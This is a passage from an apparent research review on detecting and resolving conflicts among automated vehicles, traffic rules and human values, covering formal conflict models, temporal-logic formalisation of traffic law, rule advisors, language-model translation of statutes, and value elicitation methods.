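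To check for a conflict, A's software first searches as if it controlled both cars. It looks for pairs of strategies (δA, δB′) that achieve A's goals, ΦA, where δA is a plan for A and δB′ is the help A would need from B. It then looks for pairs (δA′, δB) that achieve B's best reachable goals, ΦB, in some possible world M, where δB is something B might do for its own purposes. Finally, the software combines δA with δB. If this pair does not achieve all the goals of both cars, ΦA ∪ ΦB, in M, then A cannot rely on δA. A believes that it is in a possible conflict with B if every plan that could achieve A's goals fails in this way against something B might do.

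This test treats B as neither helpful nor hostile. Suppose the two cars are driving side by side and A only has to avoid a collision. B could swerve into A at any time, but A's software finds no conflict if it assumes that B also puts avoiding collisions first. If a car has broken down in front of B and B can no longer avoid a crash, A has to allow for anything B might do, and the software reports a conflict.

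### Two sensors that disagree

In the main example of Damm and colleagues, car A is approaching an obstacle on a two-lane highway while car B comes up from behind in the left lane. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar, a laser sensor, indicates that B is slow. No possible world fits both readings, so A has one set of possible worlds based on the radar and another based on the lidar.

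Contradictory readings do not by themselves create a conflict. Suppose A only has to avoid collisions and drive at slow or medium speed for the next three steps. It can stay in its lane, stop if necessary and wait until B has passed. This plan works whether B is fast or slow, so A does not need to find out which sensor is right.

Now suppose A must also get round the obstacle by changing lane within five steps. If B stays fast for the next three steps, A should not change lane during that time. Otherwise, A should change lane within three steps, before B passes. Achieving all these goals has a weight of 6, while any combination of goals that leaves out avoiding collisions has a weight of 0.

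If A could control B, it would succeed by making B drive fast for three steps and then pulling out behind it. But B can avoid a collision at any speed, so it has no reason to choose the one A needs. A has to wait if B stays fast, but move early if B slows down. Watching B first does not solve this, because B may slow down only in the third step, when A has to choose its own move without knowing B's. Every plan therefore fails against some reasonable choice by B, and A's software reports a possible conflict.

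### Four steps towards a resolution

Damm and colleagues propose four steps for resolving such a conflict. Each step requires more cooperation than the last and leaves the cars with less privacy.

The cars first share observations. B reports that it is fast, and if A's software ranks this report above A's own sensor data, it rules out every possible world in which B is slow. Changing lane behind B then becomes a winning strategy. In the preprint's formal version, however, A needs to know B's speed for the next three steps, not just its current speed, and that is already a small part of B's plan.

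If observations do not settle the matter, the cars share parts of their strategies. Suppose A has established that B is fast, but B is still far enough away that it could brake hard, in which case A would do better to go first. A requests B's plan. If B reports that it does not plan to slow down, A can discard the possible worlds in which B slows down and again plan to change lane behind B.

If B does not disclose its plans, the cars share goals instead. A tells B that it needs B to keep driving fast, and B adopts this as its own goal. The result for A is the same as before, but B has accepted a new constraint on its driving for A's benefit.

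In the last step, the cars agree on which goals to give up. Suppose both cars aim to avoid a collision and go fast, and A also aims to change lane immediately, but they cannot achieve all of these goals. A joint weighting assigns a value to each combination of goals, and the cars choose the most valuable combination they can achieve together. Here, avoiding collisions comes first, and B's goals outrank A's because B is in the fast lane. B therefore keeps its speed, and A gives up going fast and changing lane immediately.

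The advantage of this order is that the cars give up nothing until they have ruled out a misunderstanding. But every step depends on truthful and timely answers. A company could program its cars to report falsely that they are fast whenever this would make other cars wait, and nothing in the model discourages this.

Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues (2026) examine in *Explain it for Safety* whether explanations between road users could reduce the risk in conflicts. In one of their examples, car A must swerve round an obstacle into the oncoming lane and needs car B to move aside. They imagine a certification code that would require automated vehicles to save lives and help where possible. If B were certified, it would probably try to make room, but otherwise it might not, even if it received a perfect explanation instantly. If a person is driving B, A cannot directly exchange observations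 and plans with it. The four steps will therefore often be unavailable while most cars have human drivers.

The fourth step is also incomplete because, as Schwammberger and colleagues point out, the 2019 model does not cover the negotiation itself. It identifies the combinations of goals the cars could agree on, but it needs an outside arbiter if they cannot agree.

### Actual and believed conflicts

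A car's software can search only its own possible worlds, so any conflict it detects is a believed conflict. An actual conflict exists in the real situation, which the model represents as a separate world called the ground truth. The software can therefore detect a conflict that does not exist or miss one that does.

Schwammberger and colleagues give an example of a conflict that is believed but not actual. Car A asks car B to move aside, but B's software wrongly classifies the edge of its lane as slippery and so treats moving over as unsafe. There is actually room for both cars to reach their goals, and better information would remove the conflict.

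The opposite error is more troublesome, because nothing prompts the car to look for better information. In Rakow and colleagues' example, the car that passes a cyclist too closely has two goals, saving travel time and not causing discomfort to vulnerable road users, but it cannot detect discomfort and so registers no conflict. None of the four steps can begin, because they all start from a detected conflict. Someone with more information, such as a developer running a simulation or a cyclist who complains, has to find the conflict instead. Damm and colleagues' framework can represent the ground truth, but their 2019 analysis covers only believed conflicts.

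### Tracing a conflict to its evidence

Once A has detected a conflict, it still has to work out what to ask B. The model of Damm and colleagues therefore labels each piece of information with its source, as in "radar: car B is fast". The source, called a belief atom, may be a sensor, a rule or a goal. The software must accept or reject all the information from one atom together. A justification graph then groups the atoms into larger units that must not contain contradictions. The radar and the lidar go into separate units, and each unit supports its own set of possible worlds.

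To find out why a plan fails, the software writes the evidence, the plan and the goals as logical statements. If the plan cannot achieve the goals, these statements contradict one another. The software then looks for an unsatisfiable core, a group of statements that contradict one another but would be consistent if any one were removed. The labels on the statements in this core show which evidence and goals rule out the plan.

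In the highway example, the plan to change lane at once fails in the worlds based on the radar. Its core would contain the radar reading and the goal of letting a fast car pass first, but not irrelevant readings such as the state of the road far ahead. The plan to wait fails in the worlds based on the lidar, so its core would contain the lidar reading. Together, the two cores show that the conflict comes from uncertainty about B's speed. Engineers could use the same method after an incident to trace a decision to a particular sensor or goal.

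Damm and colleagues tested the analysis with a Java program and Yices, a solver that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. They modelled two cars that move between discrete positions on a two-lane highway, and built a separate version of the model for each consistent set of evidence. They represented the resolution steps as additional constraints, for example that B announces it will slow down at the fourth time step. The solver then searched for a course of events in which a goal fails. If it found one, A could not count on reaching the goal; if none existed, A was certain to reach it within the period modelled.

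Damm and colleagues showed that an existing solver can carry out this kind of analysis on what they call a toy example. They don't report running times, the number of scenarios or a comparison with another method, so the experiment provides no evidence that the analysis would work in real traffic. The program also used a restricted version of the logic, and they knew of no efficient solver for the full version.

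### An agent for moral and social obligations

The 2019 model requires two agents, but in the dog example a single vehicle has to choose. Rakow and colleagues mention a simpler case in which one evasive manoeuvre risks hitting a pet and the other risks damaging the vehicle. To fit such cases into the model, they add an imaginary agent, E, whose goals represent the vehicle's moral and social obligations, so that a value conflict becomes a conflict of goals between the vehicle, A, and E. Unlike another car, E cannot obstruct A, so A can always disregard it.

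Rakow and colleagues do not test this extension on the pet case, but the case meets all three conditions if we assume, for simplicity, that each manoeuvre is certain to cause its harm. Let A's goal be to stay undamaged and E's goal be to spare the pet. A can stay undamaged by hitting the pet, E's goal succeeds if A takes the other manoeuvre, and no manoeuvre achieves both, so A and E are in conflict. The version with possible worlds gives the same result, because every plan that keeps the car undamaged defeats E's goal.

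The model can detect the dilemma, but resolving it is harder. Schwammberger and colleagues regard a conflict as resolved for A once A has a winning strategy from its own point of view. This is a demanding test against another car but a trivial one against E, since A can reach its own goals by ignoring E. Asking E for information does not help either, because E has no sensors or plans. A can only give up one of the goals, and the people who set the weights decide which one. If sparing the pet has a weight of 3 and avoiding damage to the car has a weight of 2, the car accepts the damage. If the weights are reversed, it hits the pet.

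The extension does worse when both values belong to E. Suppose A is obliged to spare animals and to protect other people's property, such as a roadside barrier, but cannot do both. The second condition then fails, so there is no conflict by the simpler definition. The version with possible worlds also misses the conflict, because it compares A's plans only with the best combination of goals that E can reach. If the weights favour the animal and A has no goal that prevents it from sparing the animal, A hits the barrier and its software reports no conflict. Yet every option compromises a value, which is how Rakow and colleagues define a value conflict. Giving each value its own agent might solve the problem, but that would require a model with more than two agents.

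Galtung suggests another solution. He allowed for conflicts with a single actor (dilemmas) and held that a conflict exists when every acceptable outcome is impossible. If the only acceptable outcome is that both the animal and the barrier are unharmed, and the car cannot achieve it, the car is in conflict whether or not anyone has ranked the two. His account fits the definition of a value conflict more closely than agent E does. But designers would have to specify which outcomes are acceptable as well as which they prefer.

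Rakow and colleagues leave open how often, and in what circumstances, a vehicle may disregard E before people should consider it misaligned with its values. As a partial answer, they suggest goal patterns that specify how often the vehicle must achieve a value-based goal.

### Winning and dominant strategies

Rakow and colleagues also describe the 2019 model differently from the original paper. They write that a conflict arises when agents cannot identify a dominant strategy, one that satisfies the goals better than all alternatives. Damm and colleagues had noted that their definition could use a different type of strategy. For them, the essential point is that an agent cannot reach its goals alone but could with the other's help. Even so, replacing "winning" strategies with "dominant" ones changes which situations count as conflicts.

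Suppose A can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or on the right, and neither route affects B. Neither plan outperforms the other, so A has no dominant strategy in this sense and would be in conflict. But by the 2019 definition there is no conflict, because both plans are winning. The 2019 result is the sensible one, because A can pick either side.

In the pet case, the two definitions differ in the opposite way. Once designers rank the pet above the bodywork, accepting damage to the car is better than the alternative. There is then no conflict under the newer definition, but there is still one under the 2019 definition because A and E cannot both reach their goals. The 2019 definition is therefore more useful to developers who want a record of the values their vehicle sacrifices, provided that the competing values belong to different agents.

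### Simplifying assumptions

The model represents a conflict between two agents and treats everyone else as part of an environment that behaves in the worst possible way. This may be reasonable on an empty highway. On a shopping street, any pedestrian might step off the kerb, and a vehicle that must allow for all of them at once may have no winning strategy except to stop.

The model is also propositional, meaning that it consists of statements that are either true or false. B's speed is slow, medium or fast, and the example contains no braking distances or road friction. The model has no probabilities either, so if the lidar were wrong in 999 out of 1,000 such disagreements, the worlds based on its reading would still count fully and could rule out an otherwise good plan. Damm and colleagues planned to add arithmetic and probabilistic reasoning.

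A's software also assumes that B takes one of the worlds A considers possible to be the real one. Damm and colleagues note that this fails when A has detected an obstacle but believes that B has not. On the highway, B would then have no reason to expect A to pull out. The underlying logic can express such beliefs about beliefs, but Damm and colleagues left them out of the definition to keep it understandable.

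The model analyses a single frozen moment and does not account for computing time. Damm and colleagues' guarantee that the procedure will finish depends on what they call artificial assumptions, including that the two cars never wait for each other's answer. In the highway example, each car has six possible moves per step, since it can change lane or stay while speeding up, slowing down or keeping its speed. Over the ten steps of the collision goal, this gives about 60 million sequences of moves for one car and 3.7 quadrillion pairs of sequences for two. A solver can rule out many of them at once, but the published procedure goes through strategies one by one and was not designed for efficiency. In 2025, Rakow and colleagues still listed real-time decisions as an open challenge.

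Finally, Damm and colleagues do not explain where the model's weights should come from. A also has to estimate B's weights. The model assigns a weight to every combination of goals, so a car with ten goals needs 1,024 weights, unless designers can derive them from a simpler ranking.

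## How can contradictions among traffic rules be found?

A computer can search for contradictions only among rules it can process, so someone first has to translate the traffic code into logic. Translating the rules for even one road marking is difficult. German traffic law lists the solid white line as sign 295, and courts have interpreted it for many situations. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects twenty of these interpretations. A driver may not cross the line to turn left, or to pass a vehicle that is waiting to turn left. A driver may not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. A driver may cross a line that marks the edge of the carriageway, but may not cross one on the left-hand edge to park on the verge behind it.

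One of the interpretations forbids a vehicle's load from projecting over the centre line. Another lets a properly stowed load do so if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. A lawyer reads the second rule as an exception to the first, although neither refers to the other. A program given the two as separate rules will classify such a load as both forbidden and allowed.

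### Why legal text resists translation

Vague terms cause as much trouble as unstated exceptions. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff note in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention requires drivers to keep a safe distance but does not clearly define how large it is. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) write in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases in which evidence is missing. An automated vehicle records its surroundings, so they see good reason to give it precise rules.

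Legal force also varies, sometimes within a single rule. Under Rule 226 of the UK Highway Code, drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, may use fog lights, and must switch the fog lights off when visibility improves. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates the code's junction rules into a restricted form of English that a program can read. It points out that most of the rules without legal force use more nuanced terms, which people can handle but a program might not.

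The rules also change at borders. Most American states let drivers turn right at a red light, while some countries forbid it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) found that most research has covered only a subset of rules, such as those for highways. The paper describes encoding the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction and keeping it up to date as daunting.

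### One rule in temporal logic

Maierhofer and colleagues translate the rules for German motorways in four steps. They extract the rules from statutes, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restate each rule in precise ordinary language, which lawyers can check. Next they define reusable building blocks, such as "in the same lane", and finally combine these into a formula.

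Their rule on safe distance comes from the German Road Traffic Regulation and the Vienna Convention. In ordinary language, the automated car must stay far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has a fixed time, tc, to restore the distance. With shortened names, the formula is:

G((same lane ∧ other vehicle in front ∧ ¬O[0,tc](cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in))) ⇒ safe distance)

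As before, G means "always". The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". P refers to the previous moment, so "cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in)" is true only at the moment a cut-in starts. O[0,tc] means "at some time in the last tc seconds". The formula requires a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in the same lane, except one that started cutting in within the last tc seconds.

Each part of the formula answers a question that a short legal text leaves open:

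| Question | Answer in the formula | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicles are in front? | Those that share a lane with the car and whose rear is ahead of its front bumper | A vehicle straddling two lanes counts in both |
| How far is safe? | Far enough to avoid a collision after a sudden stop | Engineers must assume reaction times and braking power |
| What follows a cut-in? | The car has tc seconds to restore the distance | During that time, this formula would even let the car move closer |
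| What about vehicles beyond sensor range? | A separate rule limits the car's speed | A check of this formula alone ignores them |

The safe following distance depends heavily on the assumptions about braking. If a car following another at 100 km/h reacts within half a second and can brake just as hard, a gap of 14 metres is enough to avoid a collision. A German rule of thumb that Manas and colleagues mention sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h, which gives 50 metres. The two-second gap that British drivers learn is 56 metres at this speed.

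Precise rules make contradictions easier to see. The section of German law that requires a safe distance also forbids drivers from braking abruptly without good reason. When another vehicle cuts in, the car may have to brake sharply to restore the safe distance. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore do not count braking as unnecessary if the vehicle ahead is too close.

Two of their other rules may also contradict each other, though this is easier to overlook. One forbids a car to impede traffic by driving too slowly. They assume that a car with nothing ahead of it should drive at its maximum allowed speed or the speed suggested for the road. The other rule forbids a car, with some exceptions, to drive faster than vehicles in the lanes to its left. Suppose the limit is 120 km/h, the right lane is empty and the only car in the left lane is doing 80. Read literally, the first rule requires a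 car entering the right lane to drive at 120, while the second limits it to 80. Whether the formulas actually contradict each other depends on how they define impeding traffic.

Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated their formulas on recorded data from more than 2,500 vehicles. Such a test measures how well vehicles comply with each rule, but it would not directly reveal a contradiction, because a situation in which no vehicle could follow every rule would look like any other violation.

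### The Digital Highway Code

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) proposes a machine-readable traffic code that a program could search for contradictions. Alves and Schwammberger turn each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states connected by steps, with clocks and conditions that control when a step may happen. Their automaton for Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code has main states for being away from a junction, at it and on it. The car may enter the junction only if no collision threatens, no pedestrian is ahead and there is a gap at least as long as the car. Otherwise, the automaton goes back and repeats the checks.

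One planned method for finding contradictions is to run several automata side by side in UPPAAL, a model checker, which is a program that explores every combination of states a system can reach. An example is a red light, which tells cars to stop, combined with a green arrow, which allows them to turn if there is enough space.

In this example, a car that waits obeys both rules, because the arrow permits the turn but does not require it. If the model checker looks only for situations in which no behaviour satisfies every rule, it will find nothing wrong. It must also look for actions that one rule permits and another forbids. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as a contradiction before they start the search.

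### An analysis in four stages

Rakow and Schwammberger developed this plan further in 2023. A realistic model would need to include pavements, trams, ambulances, police officers and bad weather, which may be too much for a model checker to explore. They therefore propose starting with a very simple model and adding detail in four stages. Developers resolve the contradictions they find at each stage before moving on. Each resolution divides the problem into separate, smaller cases that are easier to check.

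The analysis first considers the rules without the conditions under which they apply. "In villages, you may drive 50 km/h" becomes "You may drive 50 km/h", which contradicts a rule that allows 100. At this stage, should-rules are treated as must-rules so that the search also finds every clash between the two types. Developers can then program the must-rule to take priority in those cases.

Adding context removes many false alarms. The limits of 50 and 100 km/h no longer conflict if villages and the roads outside them have separate models. If two rules still conflict in the same context, developers have to rank them. However, separate models could miss a contradiction at the boundary between them. If a hedge hides the village sign until a car is almost beside it, the car must suddenly slow from 100 to 50 km/h, although another rule may forbid hard braking. Neither model covers the change from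 one limit to the other.

The next step is to model the vehicle itself, because some vehicles never face a given conflict. A heavy lorry with an ambulance behind it might have to choose between giving way and respecting the weight limit of the bridge ahead. A small pizza-delivery robot is too light for the limit to affect it. Its designers might also program it to plan so cautiously that it always has time to get out of the way. A vehicle model can also create new conflicts between the vehicle's goals and the rules. Some of these are design faults, such as when the vehicle's software lacks a rule, and developers should correct them.

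Rakow and Schwammberger would add moral values last, and only where the earlier stages show that the rules are insufficient, because moral exceptions require the vehicle to know much more than an ordinary traffic rule does. In their example, an autonomous vehicle taking a badly injured passenger to hospital is stuck behind a very slow vehicle and cannot overtake because of dense oncoming traffic. They suggest that the autonomous vehicle might mount an empty pavement if this can save a life and causes no injury or damage. To apply this exception, it would need to know, among other things, how ill the passenger is and whether the pavement is empty.

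Some contradictions, such as when a police officer's instruction conflicts with a traffic rule, are always resolved the same way, so developers can settle them once. For others, the resolution depends on the situation. The ban on driving on the pavement should prevail if the passenger is going shopping, but perhaps not if the passenger is bleeding heavily. Rakow and Schwammberger expect that in many cases the options will be neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the vehicle will be unable to decide.

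Rakow and Schwammberger call their article a vision paper. It sets out a research plan and has no results, so it leaves open how many contradictions a real traffic code contains and whether the stages would keep the models small enough to check.

### The Rules of the Road Advisor

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher had already built a working program for a different purpose, which they describe in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022). Their Rules of the Road Advisor (RoTRA) tells a car which rules apply at any moment. They examined all 307 rules in the UK Highway Code and left out those that do not concern automated cars, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility. Some rules needed several entries, so the program has 313 rules, written in Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning.

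Each entry lists a context (standard driving or an emergency), the beliefs and intentions that trigger the rule, and the resulting actions. The car sends RoTRA its context, beliefs and intentions. A rule applies if the contexts match and the car has reported every belief and intention that the rule lists. When a car leaves a foggy area with its fog lights still on, RoTRA's output is that the car must switch them off. It also returns three general duties: to show consideration for others, to drive with care and attention, and not to drive dangerously. A similar query about a red light took about a millisecond on a desktop computer.

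Collenette and colleagues tested two simulated drivers on a simple grid of roads. One followed all of RoTRA's advice. The other, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the must-rules and otherwise drove as fast as possible. Both stopped at red lights, but the morally bankrupt driver stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

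Collenette and colleagues describe this driver as technically legal, but consideration for others is also a must-rule in RoTRA. The driver broke that rule because nobody had defined consideration in terms a program could follow. Collenette and colleagues suggest that specific should-rules, such as leaving room for oncoming traffic, can partly supply the missing definition. A designer who ignores should-rules to save time may therefore break the law.

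RoTRA does not check whether its recommendations contradict one another. If a must-rule clashes with a should-rule, Collenette and colleagues expect the choice to be straightforward. If two should-rules clash, the car may follow either or neither. They do not explain what the car should do when two must-rules clash. If the law required the heavy lorry to give way to the ambulance and to stay off the bridge, and it could not do both, RoTRA would return two actions with the same label. The Highway Code implicitly ranks officers above temporary signs, temporary signs above permanent signs, and permanent signs above everyday rules. This ranking could settle some of these clashes, but RoTRA does not include it.

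Collenette and colleagues think a consistency check would be practical because there are few must-rules. Even all 313 entries form only 48,828 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly, provided someone has specified which actions exclude each other. But comparing one car's duties would miss the problem at the T-junction described earlier, where three cars each have to give way to another. Each car's only duty is to wait, which contradicts nothing, so the problem appears only in a model that contains all three cars.

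### Adapting a vehicle to another country

Contradictions can also arise between two countries' codes when a manufacturer wants to sell the same car in both. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a reasoning system for designers who face this problem. Its example is adapting a British car for the United States.

The system treats each rule as an argument for a conclusion and gives it two numbers. One identifies the country, and the other is the rule's legal strength: 4 for a duty or prohibition, 3 for something desirable, 2 for a recommendation and 1 for a permission. Two arguments conflict if they support opposite conclusions, and a weaker argument cannot defeat a stronger one.

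The British rule against turning at a red light has a strength of 4, while the American rule that may permit it has a strength of 1. The prohibition overrides the permission, so the car waits. The rules for driving on the left in Britain and on the right in the United States both have a strength of 4. Designers can break this tie by giving precedence to the rule of the country where they intend to sell the car.

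Yu and colleagues offer designers three policies. Minimal Adjustment adopts the rules with higher priority and keeps any compatible rules from the original country. Maximum Consistency follows the entire code of the country with the highest priority. Caution First keeps every compatible requirement from both countries, so the car would still carry a front number plate in American states that do not require one.

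The result for red lights shows a weakness in comparing legal strength across borders. The British prohibition has no force in the United States, so a car that never turns on red there will delay the drivers behind it for no legal reason. Maximum Consistency avoids this problem because the car would follow American law. The numbers are more useful for showing designers how serious a mistake would be than for deciding which country's rule applies.

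### Language models as translators

Translating rules by hand is slow, so researchers have begun using large language models. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system, TR2MTL, which used two of OpenAI's GPT models to turn German rules and parts of the Vienna Convention into temporal logic.

Zin and colleagues had a later model, GPT-4.1, translate their 20 interpretations of the white line into Prolog. With ordinary text and 19 worked examples in the prompt, it translated 12 correctly. With restricted English instead of ordinary text, it translated 11. Their own prompt contained no examples but told the model to identify who may do what and describe the scene before writing the rule. It produced 15 correct translations. With only 20 interpretations, three more correct translations are weak evidence that the prompt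 is better.

All three methods failed to express that a narrow lane is the reason a driver may not start to overtake. For vague terms, the model created labels such as "safe distance" but gave no number, and it tended to turn instructions such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions. Zin and colleagues' prompt correctly translated both interpretations about projecting loads, but they report that the generated code did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules prevails. A model can therefore translate every rule correctly and still produce contradictory code.

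In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (April 2026), Jian, Yu and colleagues describe a much larger system. It first works out which provisions apply to a situation and then derives what the car must and must not do. The researchers divided four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation, and built a taxonomy of traffic scenarios with 227 tags for things such as T-junctions, weather and lane markings.

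To match provisions with tags, the system prompts a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer yes or no to whether a given provision describes a scenario that includes a given tag. Training leaves the model unchanged but produces a short string of numbers for each tag, called an anchor, which the model receives along with the question. The anchor helps the model tell similar tags apart. Without it, the model often matched provisions that mentioned traffic lights to junctions and crosswalks as well.

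When the car meets a new situation, the system collects the tags that describe it and retrieves each provision whose tags are all present, much as RoTRA selects its rules. The language model then sorts the content of these provisions into duties and prohibitions.

Jian and colleagues tested the derivation on OnSite, a Chinese collection of 5,897 traffic scenarios, which they reduced to 896 distinct combinations of tags. They compared their system with the same model on its own, with additional training on legal text, and with two methods of looking up relevant documents. In the table, recall is the share of correct tags that a method finds, precision is the share of the tags it selects that are correct, and F1 combines the two. For duties and prohibitions, F1 measures how many words the output shares with requirements the researchers derived by hand.

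| Method | Recall, tags | Precision, tags | F1, tags | F1, duties | F1, prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 | 0.234 | 0.152 |
| Additional training | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Lookup of similar passages | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 | 0.364 | 0.321 |
| Lookup through a graph | 0.866 | 0.037 | 0.070 | 0.314 | 0.390 |
| Tag anchors | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.772 |

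Jian and colleagues report improvements of 29.1, 36.9 and 38.2 per cent over the best alternative, but these are differences in F1 points, so the scores for duties and prohibitions doubled. In a separate test of the matching step, handwritten definitions of each tag reached an F1 of 0.764, nearly as good as the trained anchors. Most of the gain in this step seems to come from telling the model what each tag means.

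The system is still far too unreliable to be a car's only source of law. About a quarter of its tags are wrong, and one wrong tag can prevent it from retrieving a provision that applies. Shared words are also a crude measure of legal accuracy, because a requirement can match almost word for word and still name the wrong vehicle. The system produces separate lists of duties and prohibitions but does not compare them, which would be an obvious way to look for contradictions.

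Jian and colleagues also used their system to add legal requirements to digital maps of more than 1,500 kilometres of road in nine American and Chinese regions where robotaxis operate. For a national competition in China, they turned the system into a monitor that travelled in the boot of each car and checked whether the car obeyed traffic law. Twenty automated driving systems from leading research institutions drove through 15 scenarios on real roads among simulated vehicles and pedestrians.

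More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. Seventeen of the 20 crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, but Jian and colleagues had designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving. The monitor also received the simulated road users' positions directly. On an open road it would have to rely on sensors, which may miss road users or locate them inaccurately.

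### The gap between a formula and a lawyer's reading

Even a flawless search would find contradictions only among the formulas, and these may not exist in the law if the rules were translated wrongly. Westhofen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*, met this difficulty while formalising part of the German traffic code. They called the task of making the system's interpretation of a rule match its legal meaning the congruence problem. As Rakow and Schwammberger explain, the legal meaning here is the judgement of a legal expert. A computer cannot prove that a formula agrees with that judgement, because the judgement is not a formula.

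Some developers fill the gap with observations of real traffic. Manas and colleagues describe a monitor whose developers analysed hundreds of lane changes to determine how far sideways a car can move before it interferes with others. Another group tolerated speeds up to 5 per cent above the limit to match how the limit is enforced. Such figures make a rule usable, but they reflect what drivers do or what the authorities overlook, and a court may interpret the law more strictly.

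The number chosen for a term such as "safe distance" can create or remove a contradiction. Suppose a car is nearing the end of a motorway ramp, where the rules of Maierhofer and colleagues forbid it to stop unless traffic is congested. Traffic on the motorway is moving at 100 km/h, and the car would join 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If the safe distance is set at 14 metres, the car can join lawfully. At 50 metres, it can neither join nor stop without breaking a rule, so the search finds a contradiction.

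Lawyers therefore need to take part in the translation. Maierhofer and colleagues involve them by writing each rule in ordinary language before turning it into a formula. Manas and colleagues mention a stricter arrangement, in which legal experts write the rules in restricted English and a conventional program converts them into temporal logic. This is safer than relying on a language model to interpret the rules, because the same sentence always produces the same formula. The experts still have to choose the number of metres, and a later court ruling may require them to change it.

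## How can designers learn which values matter to the people affected?

Engineers can learn from a lawyer how much room traffic law requires a car to leave when it overtakes a cyclist, but they have to ask cyclists how much room they need to feel safe and what else about a passing car bothers them. Researchers use the term value elicitation for finding out from the people affected which values a system should respect and how they rank those values. Conflict-sensitive design depends on value elicitation because the formal model can detect conflicts only among goals that someone has put into it.

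### Value sensitive design and IEEE 7000

Engineers can draw on two established methods, the older of which is value sensitive design. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) defines a value as something a person or group considers important in life, from friendship and clean air to morning tea. Designers alternate between three kinds of investigation. They work out whom the system affects and which values are at stake, they observe and question people, and they examine which values the technology makes easier or harder to uphold.

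Friedman and her co-authors distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, whom it affects although they never use it. In their example, designers of computerised medical records often had insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind, but paid too little attention to patients' privacy.

Cyclists are indirect stakeholders in every car that passes them, and designers can easily overlook them. In *A Companion App for an Autonomous Family Vehicle*, Brettin, Schräder and colleagues (2026) work with five groups: passengers, secondary users, developers, maintainers and operators. These groups suit their project, a phone app that lets a parent follow a child's journey and limit where the car may go. But if engineers used the same list to decide how the car should overtake, they could forget to ask cyclists, because the list doesn't mention them.

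Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, object that value sensitive design gives companies no strict procedure. They favour IEEE 7000, a standard that Spiekermann helped to write as vice-chair of its working group. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), sets out five processes: exploring where and how people will use the system, eliciting and ranking values, turning those values into requirements, designing to reduce the risks to them, and keeping the work transparent.

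The project team and a broad group of stakeholders identify values by answering three questions, each based on a moral theory. The first, from utilitarianism, is which values the system would help or harm if it were widely used. The second, from virtue ethics, is how it would affect people's character in the long run. The third, from duty ethics, is which affected principles the team members consider important enough to preserve in society. The questions can produce many answers. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students identified 63 values the platform could promote and 54 ways it could harm values.

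Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a ready-made list of values. They describe two groups of students who assessed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read such a list and named privacy as the main ethical issue. The other had not read it but visited the shop and talked to customers, and named helpfulness as the most important value. The customers cared less about privacy if sharing their location got them quicker service. The comparison is suggestive, but either the list or the conversations with customers could explain the difference.

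Both methods can identify people's values without showing where on the road those values will conflict. For example, the comfort of cyclists conflicts with punctuality when a car comes up behind a bicycle on a narrow street. Rakow and colleagues note that value sensitive design tries to balance such tensions but has no formal way to analyse conflicts that develop as people and vehicles interact. They propose adding a computer search for situations in which values conflict. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. They turn values into goals and then into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, which software checks for conflicts during design. Their case study is a network of medical sensors worn on the body.

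### Eliciting values in five steps

Rakow and colleagues propose a procedure of five steps and illustrate it with the lawful overtake that intimidates a cyclist.

Developers start with rough, deliberately cautious assumptions about what people value. For example, they might assume that cyclists want to feel comfortable, and give this only a little weight in the car's decisions.

They then build a simplified model of the interaction that gives each party goals, beliefs and actions. In the model, the car has the goal of saving time and the belief that a certain distance is safe, and it can follow or overtake. The cyclist wants a comfortable ride and may have to steer round a pothole. Traffic involves too many people and rules to model in full, so Rakow and colleagues recommend starting from a broad map of who is responsible for what, a technique borrowed from accident analysis.

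In the third step, a computer searches the model for conflicts, either by simulation or by reachability analysis, which systematically explores the states a system can reach. It can search from the car's point of view or use the true state of the model. Using the true state matters here because the car does not detect the conflict. The search returns scenarios in which the car obeys the law but the cyclist is still uncomfortable.

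These scenarios rest on rough assumptions and show only that a conflict is possible, so developers discuss them with stakeholders. They use descriptions, animations or interactive simulations, and vary details such as the light and the road surface. In the example, this discussion reveals problems with spray and noise, and with a large vehicle obstructing cyclists.

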